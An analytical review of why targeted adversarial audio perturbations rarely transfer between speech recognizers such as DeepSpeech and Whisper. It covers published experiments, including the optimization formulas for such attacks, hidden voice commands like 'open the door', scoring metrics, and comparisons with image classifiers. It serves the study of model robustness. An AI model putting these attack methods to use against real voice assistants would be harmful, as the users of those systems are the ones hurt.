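# Why targeted audio adversarial examples transfer poorly between speech recognizers

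## Speech recognizers, targeted perturbations and how transfer is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Voice assistants, captioning services and dictation programs depend on it, and it now relies mainly on neural networks. These networks share a weakness with the ones that classify images. Someone who can inspect the network can compute a faint noise that changes the transcript when added to a recording, while a listener notices little or nothing. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) took 100 clips from Common Voice, a public collection of recorded sentences, and picked ten wrong transcriptions for each clip. They made Mozilla's DeepSpeech recognizer output the chosen text, letter for letter, every time.

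They left open whether the same noise would also work on a different recognizer. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe this kind of transfer as the basis of most attacks on image classifiers. They found that it almost never happens between speech recognizers, even when two networks have the same design, training data and random starting point. This is hard to explain, partly because "it worked on the other recognizer" can mean several things.

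### Following one second of sound

At the usual sampling rate of 16 kHz, a one-second recording of somebody saying "good morning" is a list of 16,000 numbers, called the waveform. Each number is a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767 that represents the height of the sound wave at one instant. An attacker alters the waveform by adding a perturbation, which is itself a list of 16,000 (mostly small) numbers for each second of audio.

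A single sample carries almost no information about speech, so a recognizer first cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames. In DeepSpeech2, a recognizer from Baidu, each frame lasts 20 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, according to *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2017). Each frame therefore contains 320 samples, each second of audio contains 99 full frames, and nearly every sample falls in two frames. The front end then turns each frame into features. DeepSpeech2 uses a spectrogram, which gives the strength of the sound at 161 frequencies in each frame. Many other recognizers compress the frame further into mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a compact hand-designed description that roughly follows human hearing.

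The network reads the features in order and outputs, for each time step, a probability for every symbol it can write. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) uses 29 symbols: the letters a to z, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no new character. The version of DeepSpeech that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 50 steps a second. If someone says "good morning" in one second, its twelve characters, counting the space, are spread over 50 steps, so most steps hold a repeated letter or a blank. The recognizer merges repeats and then deletes blanks, so the steps h, h, e, e, l, blank, l, l, o become "hello". Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the training loss that lets a network learn to output these steps without labels showing which letter belongs to which frame.

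Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol at every step and then tidies up the result. Many recognizers instead use beam search, which keeps a large number of candidate texts and often weighs them with a language model, a separate estimate of which word sequences are plausible English. Beam search can change the text a lot. In one example from Hannun and colleagues, the decoder turned the network's raw output, "arther n tickets for the game", into "are there any tickets for the game".

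This last stage also affects whether an attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner built a quieter version of their noise that worked against greedy decoding. When they ran the same network with a beam search, the output no longer matched the sentence they wanted, though it was often closer to that sentence than to the original.

Nearly all the evidence on transfer comes from three recognizer designs. The first is the DeepSpeech type just described, which feeds spectrogram or MFCC features into recurrent layers that carry information from one time step to the next, and is trained with CTC loss. The 2014 original had a single recurrent layer. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) added one or more convolutional layers before the recurrent part, which could have more than one layer.

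*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed front end with convolutional layers that learn features directly from the waveform. These layers produce 49 vectors a second, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound. A Transformer, a network in which every time step can draw on every other, processes the vectors. The model again outputs one character distribution per step and is trained with a CTC loss. Before training on transcripts, it trains on unlabelled audio (self-supervised pretraining). HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM are closely related models.

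Whisper, from OpenAI, is an encoder-decoder. The encoder turns the sound into a sequence of vectors, and the decoder then writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. Whisper does not output a character for each frame, so it has no per-frame outputs to merge. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) attacked Whisper models of every size, from 39 million to 1,550 million parameters. They initially had trouble with the first token when using the standard method, and solved this by doubling that token's loss.

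### Computing the perturbation

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model produce a wrong output, roughly as defined in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). For audio, it is usually a sum x + δ, where x is the original recording and δ is the perturbation. The attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the output in advance. For example, the attacker might perturb a recording of "good morning" to make the recognizer transcribe it as "open the door".

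In the form that Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, use, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

minimize L(f(x + δ), t) + c · ‖δ‖²
subject to |δᵢ| < b for every sample i

Here f is the recognizer, t is the target sentence, and L is the loss, which is large when f gives t a low probability and shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches one. The term c · ‖δ‖² penalizes the total energy of the perturbation, and c sets the weight given to quietness relative to success. The bound b is a hard limit on how much the perturbation can change any one sample. Carlini and Wagner tighten this limit each time the attack succeeds, in search of the quietest noise that still works, whereas Olivier and colleagues hold it fixed.

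The attacker solves this problem with the same method used to train a network. During training, an optimizer computes how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss would change with each of the 16,000 samples, shifts the samples slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Those 16,000 sensitivities form the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Computing it requires access to the weights, so this is a white-box attack.

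An untargeted attack needs only a small change to the formula. The attacker replaces the target sentence with the correct transcript y and makes the loss large instead of small. This is much easier because any wrong text will do, even gibberish. On Whisper's medium-sized model, Olivier and Raj allowed 200 steps and about two minutes per clip for the untargeted attack, against 2,000 steps and about 25 minutes for the targeted one. Even with full access to the weights, the targeted attack did not always work. It succeeded on all 17 clips with the English-only "base" model, but on only 9 of the 17 with the multilingual "small" model. An untargeted success may be of little use, however, since Carlini and Wagner point out that misspelling one word of a transcript hardly helps an adversary.

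### From the surrogate to the victim

An attacker without access to a recognizer's weights can compute the perturbation using the gradients of another model, called the surrogate model, and then try the finished audio on the recognizer, called the victim model. A perturbation transfers if it works on both models, which for a targeted attack means that both output the target sentence. If the surrogate transcribes a perturbed recording of "good morning" as "open the door" and the victim transcribes it as "good mourning", the perturbation has transferred as an untargeted attack but not as a targeted one.

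There is a simple account of when to expect transfer, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out for ordinary classifiers. They measure transfer by the victim's loss on the perturbed input, and they approximate that loss by a straight line, which is reasonable as long as the perturbation is small or the loss curves gently. Write g for the surrogate's gradient and h for the victim's, both at the original recording. Under a limit e on the perturbation's length ‖δ‖, the best move for an attacker who can see only the surrogate is to go a distance e straight down its gradient:

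δ = −e · g / ‖g‖

The victim's loss then changes by δ · h, which works out as

change in the victim's loss ≈ −e · ‖h‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. (Demontis and colleagues write it for an attacker who wants to raise the loss on the correct answer. With a target sentence the attacker wants to lower a loss, and the sign flips.) The perturbation's size matters, and so does the victim's own sensitivity, ‖h‖. The cosine is the only one of these quantities that depends on the pair of models. It equals 1 when surrogate and victim are the same model, 0 when the gradients are at right angles, and it is negative when a step that helps on the surrogate does harm on the victim.

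For example, suppose a recording has two samples, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the victim's is (5, 0), so both gradients have length 5. If e is 0.1, the perturbation is −0.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.06, −0.08). It lowers the surrogate's loss by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and the victim's by 5 × 0.06 = 0.3. The victim's loss falls 60% as much because the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is 0.6.

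The two-sample example makes transfer look easier than it is. In 16,000 dimensions, two random directions are usually almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 0.008 in size. Suppose the gradients of two recognizers have a cosine of 0.01, barely better than chance. The same perturbation still lowers the surrogate's loss by 0.5, but it lowers the victim's by only 0.005. To lower the victim's loss by 0.5, the perturbation would have to be a hundred times as large, if the linear approximation held that far, which it wouldn't.

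Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, but not on speech recognizers. An experiment by Carlini and Wagner gives reason for caution in applying it to speech. When they tried a single large step along the gradient on DeepSpeech, the loss on the target sentence dropped quickly at first, then levelled off well short of success. Only an attack of many small steps succeeded. They attributed this to the non-linearity of the MFCC computation and of the many rounds of recurrent layers. A single step was enough for untargeted attacks.

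One can still apply the formula to each small step and add up the results, but the cosine at the original recording is then only the first of thousands, and later ones may be lower. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that, on image classifiers, the gradients of surrogate and victim may grow increasingly different after some initial steps of the attack. If speech recognizers behave similarly, most of the changes made in a long attack affect only the surrogate. Demontis and colleagues also go beyond the starting gradients by measuring how much the surrogate's loss at a given input varies when one retrains the surrogate on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. If it varies a lot, a low point in the loss that the attacker finds on one trained copy may be nowhere near a low point on the next. This would apply to two recognizers with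 identical designs as much as to two with different designs.

A perturbation may lower the victim model's loss without changing the transcript. In the example that Carlini and Wagner plot, the target sentence appeared only after the CTC loss fell below 10. A perturbation could therefore greatly reduce the victim's loss and still count as a failure if transfer is measured only by whether the target sentence appears.

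### Keeping score

The standard measure is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the reference text. If the target sentence is "open the door" and the victim outputs "open a door", one word in three has been substituted, so the WER is 33%. Olivier and colleagues define word-level success for targeted attacks as 1 minus the WER, which is 67% here. Exact-match success is zero because the output differs from the target. Carlini and Wagner counted only exact matches as successes, with no misspellings or extra characters, and Olivier and Raj also required an exact match for their targeted attacks on Whisper.

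WER can exceed 100%. If the correct transcript was "good morning", the output "open a door" has two substitutions and one insertion against a two-word reference, which gives a WER of 150%. Olivier and colleagues therefore floor word-level targeted success at 0 and cap untargeted success, which is the WER against the correct transcript, at 100%. Under these measures, "open a door" scores 100% for untargeted success and two thirds for word-level targeted success, but it fails the exact-match test for targeted success.

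The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. Turning "open a door" into "open the door" takes three edits, and the reference has 13 characters counting spaces, so the CER is 23% and character-level success is 77%. That is ten points higher than word-level success for the same output. Character-level scores especially overstate the success of weak attacks, because any two English sentences have letters in common. Olivier and colleagues found that the CER between two random sentences averages about 80–85%. A perturbation that does nothing can therefore score 15 or 20% at the character level, so they treat only scores above 20% as signs of partial success.

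A mean word-level success rate of 50% could mean that half the clips produce the whole target sentence or that every clip produces half of it. An attacker who wants a voice assistant to obey a command would succeed half the time in the first case and might never succeed in the second. Partial matches are still useful for studying why transfer fails, because they show that some of the perturbation's effect carries over.

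Strictly defined, the transfer rate is the share of perturbations successful on the surrogate that also succeed on the victim, and it means little without the success criterion. It can also depend on direction, since a perturbation computed on model A may succeed on model B while one computed on B fails on A. To account for this, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues trained five recognizers in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested each one's perturbations on the other four, and averaged the results.

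The remaining number to watch is loudness. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the recording with the perturbation in decibels:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖ / ‖δ‖)

A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a quieter perturbation. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 1,000 on the 16-bit scale, a perturbation with a typical amplitude of 32 gives an SNR of 30 dB, and one of 10 gives 40 dB. Olivier and Raj say they counted a targeted attack on Whisper as successful only above 30 dB, but the successful attacks on the two largest multilingual models averaged 29.5 and 26.6 dB, so they must have counted some attacks below that limit. Carlini and Wagner's figure of −31 dB compares the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording, so it is not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB.

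None of these figures measures what people hear. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cautions that SNR reflects the change to the signal, not a listener's perception of it. Qin and colleagues made use of this difference by shaping their perturbations so that louder sounds in the recording mask them. SNR is more useful than perceptibility for studying transfer, however, because it fixes e in the formula above. A perturbation 10 dB louder is about 3.2 times as large and, to a first approximation, moves the victim's loss 3.2 times as far, so transfer rates obtained at different SNRs are hard to compare. The hundredfold increase needed at a cosine of 0.01 is 40 dB, which would make a barely audible perturbation at an SNR of 40 dB as loud as the speech itself.

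## How completely targeted transfer failed between near-identical recognizers

Carlini and Wagner did not test transfer, but they noted that researchers believed it to be a fundamental property of neural networks, and they expected that their attack could be extended to recognizers with secret weights. But when they added faint random noise to a perturbed recording, the target sentence disappeared, even though ordinary recordings kept their transcripts under the same noise. They could compute a perturbation that survived the noise, but it was about 10 dB louder. If faint noise can undo the attack even on the network whose gradients produced it, a different set of weights might easily do the same.

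### The first attempts

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, had already tested transfer to a commercial service. They computed perturbations on their own network, a relative of DeepSpeech2, played the results to an Android phone and noted what the Google Voice application transcribed. Google Voice got the original recordings almost right, but with the perturbation "Her bearing was graceful and animated" became "Mary was grateful then admitted". *Houdini* concludes that adversarial examples transfer between speech recognizers, as they do between image models, but its test was untargeted. It also gives only a couple of examples and no success rate, and does not check what random noise of the same loudness would do.

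The targeted attack in *Houdini* barely worked even on the network used to compute it. When the target sounded like the original sentence, the output came fairly close: a target of "a green thank saint frenzier" produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia", a word-level success of 40%. When the target sounded very different, the output was wrong but not necessarily similar to the target. There was therefore little targeted success to transfer. Abdullah and colleagues' survey nevertheless cites *Houdini* as one of two papers that tested transfer largely without success, which is misleading because the paper's transfer result was untargeted and positive.

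The other paper, *CommanderSong* (2018), reports a failed targeted test. It hid commands such as "Echo open the front door" in songs, using perturbations computed on Kaldi, an open-source recognizer that combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical model of how speech sounds follow one another. When the team tested several of the songs on DeepSpeech, it did not transcribe a single command correctly, although some of their songs did work on iFlytek, a Chinese commercial recognizer. The DeepSpeech test included both songs intended for direct input, which had an SNR of 14 to 18.6 dB, and songs intended for loudspeakers, which had an SNR below 2 dB. The commands failed even in the loudspeaker songs, where the perturbation was nearly as strong as the music.

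They also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten of the songs until DeepSpeech output the commands too. Kaldi still recognized the commands afterwards. So some recordings can make two very different recognizers output the same chosen sentence, but the attack on Kaldi alone didn't find one.

Few other researchers had tested targeted transfer. Abdullah and colleagues emailed the teams that had published earlier attacks on voice systems, and those behind at least seven gradient-based attacks replied that they had not tested transfer and did not expect it to work. Cisse and colleagues gave this reply despite their test with the phone, presumably because they took the question to be about targeted attacks.

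### 17,243 files

Kaldi and DeepSpeech differ in almost every respect, so a failed transfer between them reveals little about the cause. Abdullah and colleagues removed most of the differences by training nine copies of Mozilla's DeepSpeech on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings, with the same settings and the same split between training and test data. Each copy had 2,048 units per layer, went through the training data 13 times and reached a WER of about 8%. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the other random choices in training. An attacker in this setup knows everything about how the victim was trained except the seed.

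They took the 98 clips from the LibriSpeech test set that every copy transcribed correctly, and chose 11 target sentences, including "open the door", "transfer money to my account" and "the fault dear is not in our stars". For each clip and target, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on the surrogate for 1,000 steps and saved files at various points. Some files were quiet and produced the target sentence with low confidence, while others were louder and produced it with confidence above 0.9. There were 17,243 files in total, ranging from 1,086 for "browse to evil website" to 2,253 for "open the door".

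They then ran every file through the other copies, and none of these victims output the target sentence. They also checked each victim's ten most likely transcriptions, and the target sentence did not appear there either.

The second check is useful because the candidates in a beam search often differ by only a word or a few letters. If a victim had output "open the daughter", "open the door" would probably have been in its top ten. The check therefore rules out most near misses, but it doesn't show how much closer the attack brought the victims' output to the target. Abdullah and colleagues report neither the victims' loss on the target sentence nor a word-level score.

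Two networks with the same seed should be even more alike, since they begin with identical weights. Abdullah and colleagues also tested this case and again found no successes and no target sentence in the top ten. However, their descriptions of the set-up conflict. According to the text, they trained another nine networks with the same seed, but according to the caption of the results table, they tried the files on eight networks with different seeds and one with the same seed. Their web page links to this preprint as the full paper and does not mention the discrepancy. If only one victim shared the surrogate's seed, the result is much weaker evidence about same-seed networks in general.

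The failure might also have come from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tends to stop near the point where the surrogate first outputs the target. The team repeated the experiment with projected gradient descent, a standard attack on image models that keeps the limit on each sample fixed (here at 5%) instead of tightening it after each success. It can go on raising the surrogate's confidence long after the target sentence first appears. They kept only files with a confidence above 0.9, and none of them transferred. The total in their table, 239,968 files, omits the row for "open the door"; including it gives 304,261.

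Abdullah and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of targeted transfer comes from an inherent property of speech recognizers, not from the attacks used. Their support for this conclusion is thin, because it rests on two attacks that both follow the gradient of a single surrogate. Chen and colleagues (2021) later reported a contrary result. The range of recognizers is also narrow, since the evidence comes from older models of the DeepSpeech type, as Olivier and colleagues point out.

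### Aiming for the runner-up

"Open the door" has nothing to do with what the speaker in an audiobook clip is saying. To find out whether transfer is possible at all, Abdullah and colleagues also tried the easiest targets they could think of, namely the second- and third-likeliest transcriptions of each clip. In their illustration, the likeliest transcription is "Mary had a little lamb" and the second-likeliest is "Mary belittled a lamb". Getting from one to the other should take a much smaller change than getting to "open the door". Some of these perturbations did transfer:

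| Target sentence | Transfer rate, low confidence | Transfer rate, high confidence | Target among the victim's ten likeliest outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-likeliest transcription | 6.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Third-likeliest transcription | 3.0% | 31% | 63% |
| One of the 11 unrelated sentences | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abdullah and colleagues say in their abstract that attacks "almost universally fail to transfer". That fits these figures, which include a transfer rate of two in five, better than the statement in their appendix that, generally speaking, none of the attacks they tried will transfer to another instance of the same recognizer.

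High-confidence files transferred about six times as often as low-confidence files when the target was the second-likeliest transcription, and about ten times as often when it was the third. Abdullah and colleagues explain this by the networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible recordings where a network's output switches from one text to another. A low-confidence file lies just across the surrogate's boundary, and the victim's boundary is in a slightly different place, so the file may well be on the wrong side of it. A high-confidence file lies further across the surrogate's boundary, so it is more likely to be across the victim's too. But high-confidence files are also louder, and the team don't report the SNR of either group, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement comes from a better perturbation and how much from a bigger one. Higher confidence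 and greater loudness were not enough to make files targeting the 11 unrelated sentences transfer.

The difference between the second and third most likely transcriptions is less certain. The team report a significant drop in the transfer rate, from 6.5% to 3.0%. If each of the 98 clips counts as one trial, that is about six clips against three, with margins of error of roughly 5 and 3 percentage points. Chance could also explain the drop from 40% to 31%, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than these margins suggest because the same clips were used for both targets.

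Abdullah and colleagues don't report how often the surrogate's second choice is already in the victim's top ten before the attack, which makes the 68% hard to interpret. Networks trained on the same data probably have similar runners-up, so this may often be the case. The 40% is better evidence because every network transcribed the original clips correctly, so the runner-up reached first place only after the recording was changed. Random noise of the same loudness might occasionally have the same effect, but they don't report testing it.

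### How much zero successes prove

Zero successes in 17,243 attempts can look like proof that targeted transfer is impossible for unrelated sentences. To see how much it actually proves, suppose that there are n independent trials and that each has the same probability p of success. The probability of seeing no successes is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05 and solve:

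(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 17,243, it gives an upper limit of about 0.017%.

But the files were not independent trials. They came from at most 98 × 11 = 1,078 pairs of a clip and a target sentence, an average of 16 files per pair, and some were snapshots of the same attack a few steps apart. If a snapshot from step 103 fails on the victim, the one from step 110 will probably fail too. It makes more sense to treat each pair as one trial, which succeeds if any of its files works on any of the victims. Then n is 1,078 and, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.3% of pairs (3/1,078) would yield a file that transfers. The hundreds of thousands of files from projected gradient descent don't lower this limit, because they reuse the clips and nine of the 11 sentences. They only make it less likely that the choice of attack was responsible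 for the failures.

The 0.3% upper limit also depends on assumptions that the experiment doesn't guarantee. One assumption is that the pairs are independent, although every clip appears in 11 of them. If a few unusual clips would transfer with any target and the others never would, the number of trials is effectively the number of clips, and the limit rises to about 3%. Another is that every pair produced at least one file that worked on the surrogate. Any pair that didn't would have to be left out, which would raise the limit a little.

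A bigger gap is that the calculation treats the clips and sentences as a sample but takes the surrogate and the victims as given. If some DeepSpeech networks were vulnerable to transferred perturbations and others were immune, nine immune victims in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that at most about 28% of such networks are vulnerable. There is no particular reason to think that networks trained in the same way vary this much, but testing 17,243 files on nine victims still gives much better information about recordings than about recognizers.

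The limit applies only to exact matches, to short sentences unrelated to the clip, and to perturbations computed on one surrogate at a time. Under those conditions, the failure is about as complete as an experiment of this size could show. If the true transfer rate were 0.1%, the experiment would still have had about a one in three chance of finding no transfers, but a rate of 5% is not plausible.

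### Does randomness in GPU training explain it?

Abdullah and colleagues attribute the differences between networks with the same design, data and seed to the graphics processors (GPUs) on which they trained them. A GPU divides a long sum among many small processors and may add up the partial results in whatever order they arrive. Computers round intermediate results, so the order can change the last digits. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so these tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps until the two networks have noticeably different decision boundaries. According to Abdullah and colleagues, this is why the perturbations fail, and an attacker would have to predict the GPU's randomness to make them work.

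Randomness in training must be part of the explanation, because without it both runs would produce exactly the same network, and every perturbation that worked on one would work on the other. For the same reason, repeating the experiment with the randomness switched off would not help much. The perturbations would transfer, but only because the surrogate and the victim would be the same model.

The explanation leaves out why a difference between two networks should prevent transfer. Image classifiers also train on GPUs, usually from different seeds and often with different designs, yet they share many adversarial examples, as Abdullah and colleagues stress. If their training is just as random, randomness alone can't explain why speech is different. Recognizers would also have to be more sensitive to it, either because small differences grow more during their training or because targeted perturbations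 for speech tolerate less difference between networks. Abdullah and colleagues did not test either idea.

Their results also show that the randomness alone does not block transfer. It affected the networks in the runner-up test just as much, yet 40% of the high-confidence perturbations transferred. That test could have revealed more if they had reported results separately for victims with the same seed and victims with different seeds. Changing the seed changes all the starting weights, a far bigger disturbance than a rounding error. If same-seed victims had done much better, that would have suggested that small differences in training matter a lot. With the 11 unrelated sentences, both groups scored zero, so the comparison is uninformative.

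The same group later produced stronger evidence against the GPU explanation. For *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah and colleagues trained five recognizers that recognized only spoken digits and shared every setting, including the seed. The recognizers were not exact copies, since they agreed with each other only 92% of the time, yet 42% of the targeted perturbations transferred. They had about 250,000 weights and only nine possible words, whereas DeepSpeech has millions of weights and can output any sentence, so network size and task difficulty are more plausible causes than the GPU.

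## What the comparison with images shows

Explanations for poor transfer in speech usually start from a contrast with images, where perturbations are reputed to transfer easily. Abdullah and colleagues begin *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* with this contrast. They write that in some domains an attacker can make a victim model produce a chosen output even if the victim's design, training data and settings differ from the surrogate's. They put the transfer rate between image models at nearly 100%.

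This claim compares images with speech, but the type of attack and the size of the task also differ. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) describes great success with untargeted transfer between image models but a reputation for extreme difficulty with targeted transfer, and the DeepSpeech failures were all targeted. Some image classifiers also choose between only ten labels, while DeepSpeech can output any sentence. If these two differences account for the whole contrast, there is nothing special about speech to explain.

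### A perfect score on handwritten digits

The figure of nearly 100% matches a test in the appendix of Abdullah and colleagues' paper. They trained small image classifiers on MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits. The classifiers had about 250,000 weights, like the team's spoken-digit recognizers, and were 94% accurate. The attack took many small steps towards a chosen wrong digit. It could change each pixel by at most 0.1 in one run and 0.05 in another, presumably on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Every perturbation transferred, at both limits and after any number of steps.

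Only 42% of the perturbations for spoken digits transferred, even though the team put no such limit on their size and the recognizers agreed with each other slightly more often than the image classifiers did (92% against 89%). Abdullah and colleagues infer that something in the speech pipeline hinders transfer. The inference is reasonable for these two kinds of network, but the perfect score is weak evidence about images in general.

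MNIST is close to the easiest case for targeted transfer. With ten labels, a perturbation that pushes the victim to a random wrong answer will produce the target label about one time in nine. The images have only 784 pixels, so the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.036, compared with 0.008 for a second of audio. The surrogate and the victim also had the same design and training data. The team don't report how many perturbations worked on the surrogate. If the limit of 0.05 ruled out all but the easiest cases, the 100% figure covers only those.

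Image perturbations also transfer poorly through some kinds of network. When the team flattened pictures of digits into long rows of pixels and fed them to their speech pipeline, only 19% of the perturbations transferred.

### One label in a thousand

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, ran a much harder test. They used five networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large public image collection: three versions of ResNet (with 50, 101 and 152 layers), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly and chose a target label for each that was far in meaning from the correct one, such as "sea lion" for a pug. They computed perturbations on one network at a time and tested the perturbed images on the other four.

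The untargeted images fooled the victim in 80% of cases on average, and in 61 to 95% depending on the pair of networks. The targeted images produced the target label in 1.6% of cases on average, with a range of 0 to 4%. Both kinds of perturbation were about the same size, roughly 23 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255, which is fairly large. Larger perturbations did no better. Even between the three closely related ResNets, only 1 to 4% of the targeted images transferred. So with one surrogate and an ordinary attack, targeted transfer was nearly as rare between large image classifiers as between speech recognizers.

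Liu and colleagues also measured the angles between the networks' gradients and found that all the cosines were close to 0. By the formula of Demontis and colleagues, small perturbations should then hardly transfer, yet four in five untargeted adversarial images transferred. The perturbations weren't small, so the straight-line approximation behind the formula may not hold for them. Still, a low cosine at the original input can't explain why speech differs from images, because image classifiers have low cosines too.

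Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to images around one photograph of an anemone fish. They moved away from the photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction, and recorded each network's label at every point of the resulting plane. The region with the correct label had nearly the same edges for all five networks, so a perturbation large enough to make one network mislabel the image will often make the others mislabel it too. But at most 21 of the 1,000 labels appeared on any one network's map, so a given target label was almost certainly missing. This is only one photograph and one plane, but it fits the difference between 80% and 1.6%.

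Liu and colleagues got much better results by computing each perturbation on four networks at once and trying it on the fifth. The attack minimizes

L = −log( (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4 )

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the target label. The fifth network now output the target label for 11 to 46% of the images, depending on which network it was. The three ResNets were the easiest victims, at 38 to 46%, and each of them had two relatives among the surrogates. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had none, and scored 24% and 11%. Untargeted images computed in the same way fooled the fifth network at least 94% of the time.

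The loss can be low even when one of the four surrogates doesn't output the target label. If three of them give that label a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.675 and the loss is only 0.39. In practice, individual surrogates output the target label for 63 to 99% of the images.

The team also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial service that describes pictures with its own set of labels, and judged by eye whether the labels were close to the target. By this test, 18% of the images made with four surrogates succeeded, against 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone. For a picture of rosehips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha, gold, temple, celebration, artistic". Judging speech this way would mean accepting "unlock the gate" for "open the door", which is far more lenient than requiring an exact match.

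### Longer attacks and a different loss

Zhao and colleagues showed that the poor results with one surrogate were partly due to how the attacks were run. Earlier researchers had typically stopped after 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for an untargeted attack but not for a targeted one. Zhao and colleagues ran 300 steps. They also randomly resized and padded the image during the attack, so that the perturbation would not depend on details that only the surrogate responds to.

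Their other change was to the loss. A classifier gives each label a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Most attacks minimize the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a target label with probability p. If z is the target label's logit, the two losses and their slopes are

cross-entropy loss: L = −log p, with slope dL/dz = p − 1
logit loss: L = −z, with slope dL/dz = −1

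Once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 0.99, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit is only −0.01, a hundredth of what it was near p = 0. Zhao and colleagues argue that the attack therefore stalls, while the logit loss keeps pushing the image toward the target class. This explanation is probably incomplete, because their attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which doesn't change when the gradient shrinks. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) focuses on the gap between the target's logit and those of its closest rivals. With cross-entropy, this gap grows quickly only in the first few steps, but with the logit loss it keeps growing.

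The combined improvements were large. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a network of a different design, targeted transfer was 27% after 20 steps with cross-entropy, 43% after 300 steps, and 72.5% after 300 steps with the logit loss. No pixel changed by more than 16 out of 255. But this was the best of twelve pairs:

| Surrogate | Victim: ResNet-50 | Victim: DenseNet-121 | Victim: VGG-16 | Victim: Inception-v3 |
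|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.7% | – | 38.7% | 7.6% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 13.2% | – | 0.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 2.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | – |

The average is 23%, and half the pairs are below 10%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are good surrogates because of their skip connections, which pass information directly from earlier layers to later ones. Results from the top or bottom row alone would be misleading, because targeted images appear to transfer easily in the top row and hardly at all in the bottom one.

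Abdullah and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 1,000 steps, so too few steps can't explain the DeepSpeech failures. Neither of the attacks they used included anything like the random resizing, so their tests are closer to Liu and colleagues' tests with one surrogate than to the tests that used resizing.

Researchers have continued to improve on this. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) reports an average gain of 6% over an earlier method, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Other researchers train a separate network to generate the perturbations, which takes far more computing. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) still treats targeted transfer as having difficulties beyond those of untargeted attacks.

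*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) uses a looser standard of success. It generates adversarial images using ResNet-50, tests them on five other classifiers, and counts an attack as successful if the target is among the victim's five most likely labels. Transfer rates still depended on the victim. For all three methods tested, the rate was highest on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, and lowest on VGG-19. The paper also gives an average that excludes images whose target was already in the victim's top five before the attack. By comparison, the 11 unrelated sentences never reached a DeepSpeech victim's top ten.

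### Sound with a single label

Targeted perturbations can transfer between speaker recognition systems, so sound itself isn't the obstacle. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) attacked these systems, which identify who is talking regardless of the words. Each system had five enrolled speakers. It scored every speaker for each recording and named the one with the highest score, or rejected the recording if no score passed a threshold. The attacker tried to get a stranger's voice accepted as a particular enrolled speaker. Chen and colleagues estimated the surrogate's gradient without using its weights, from the scores it returned for many slightly different recordings.

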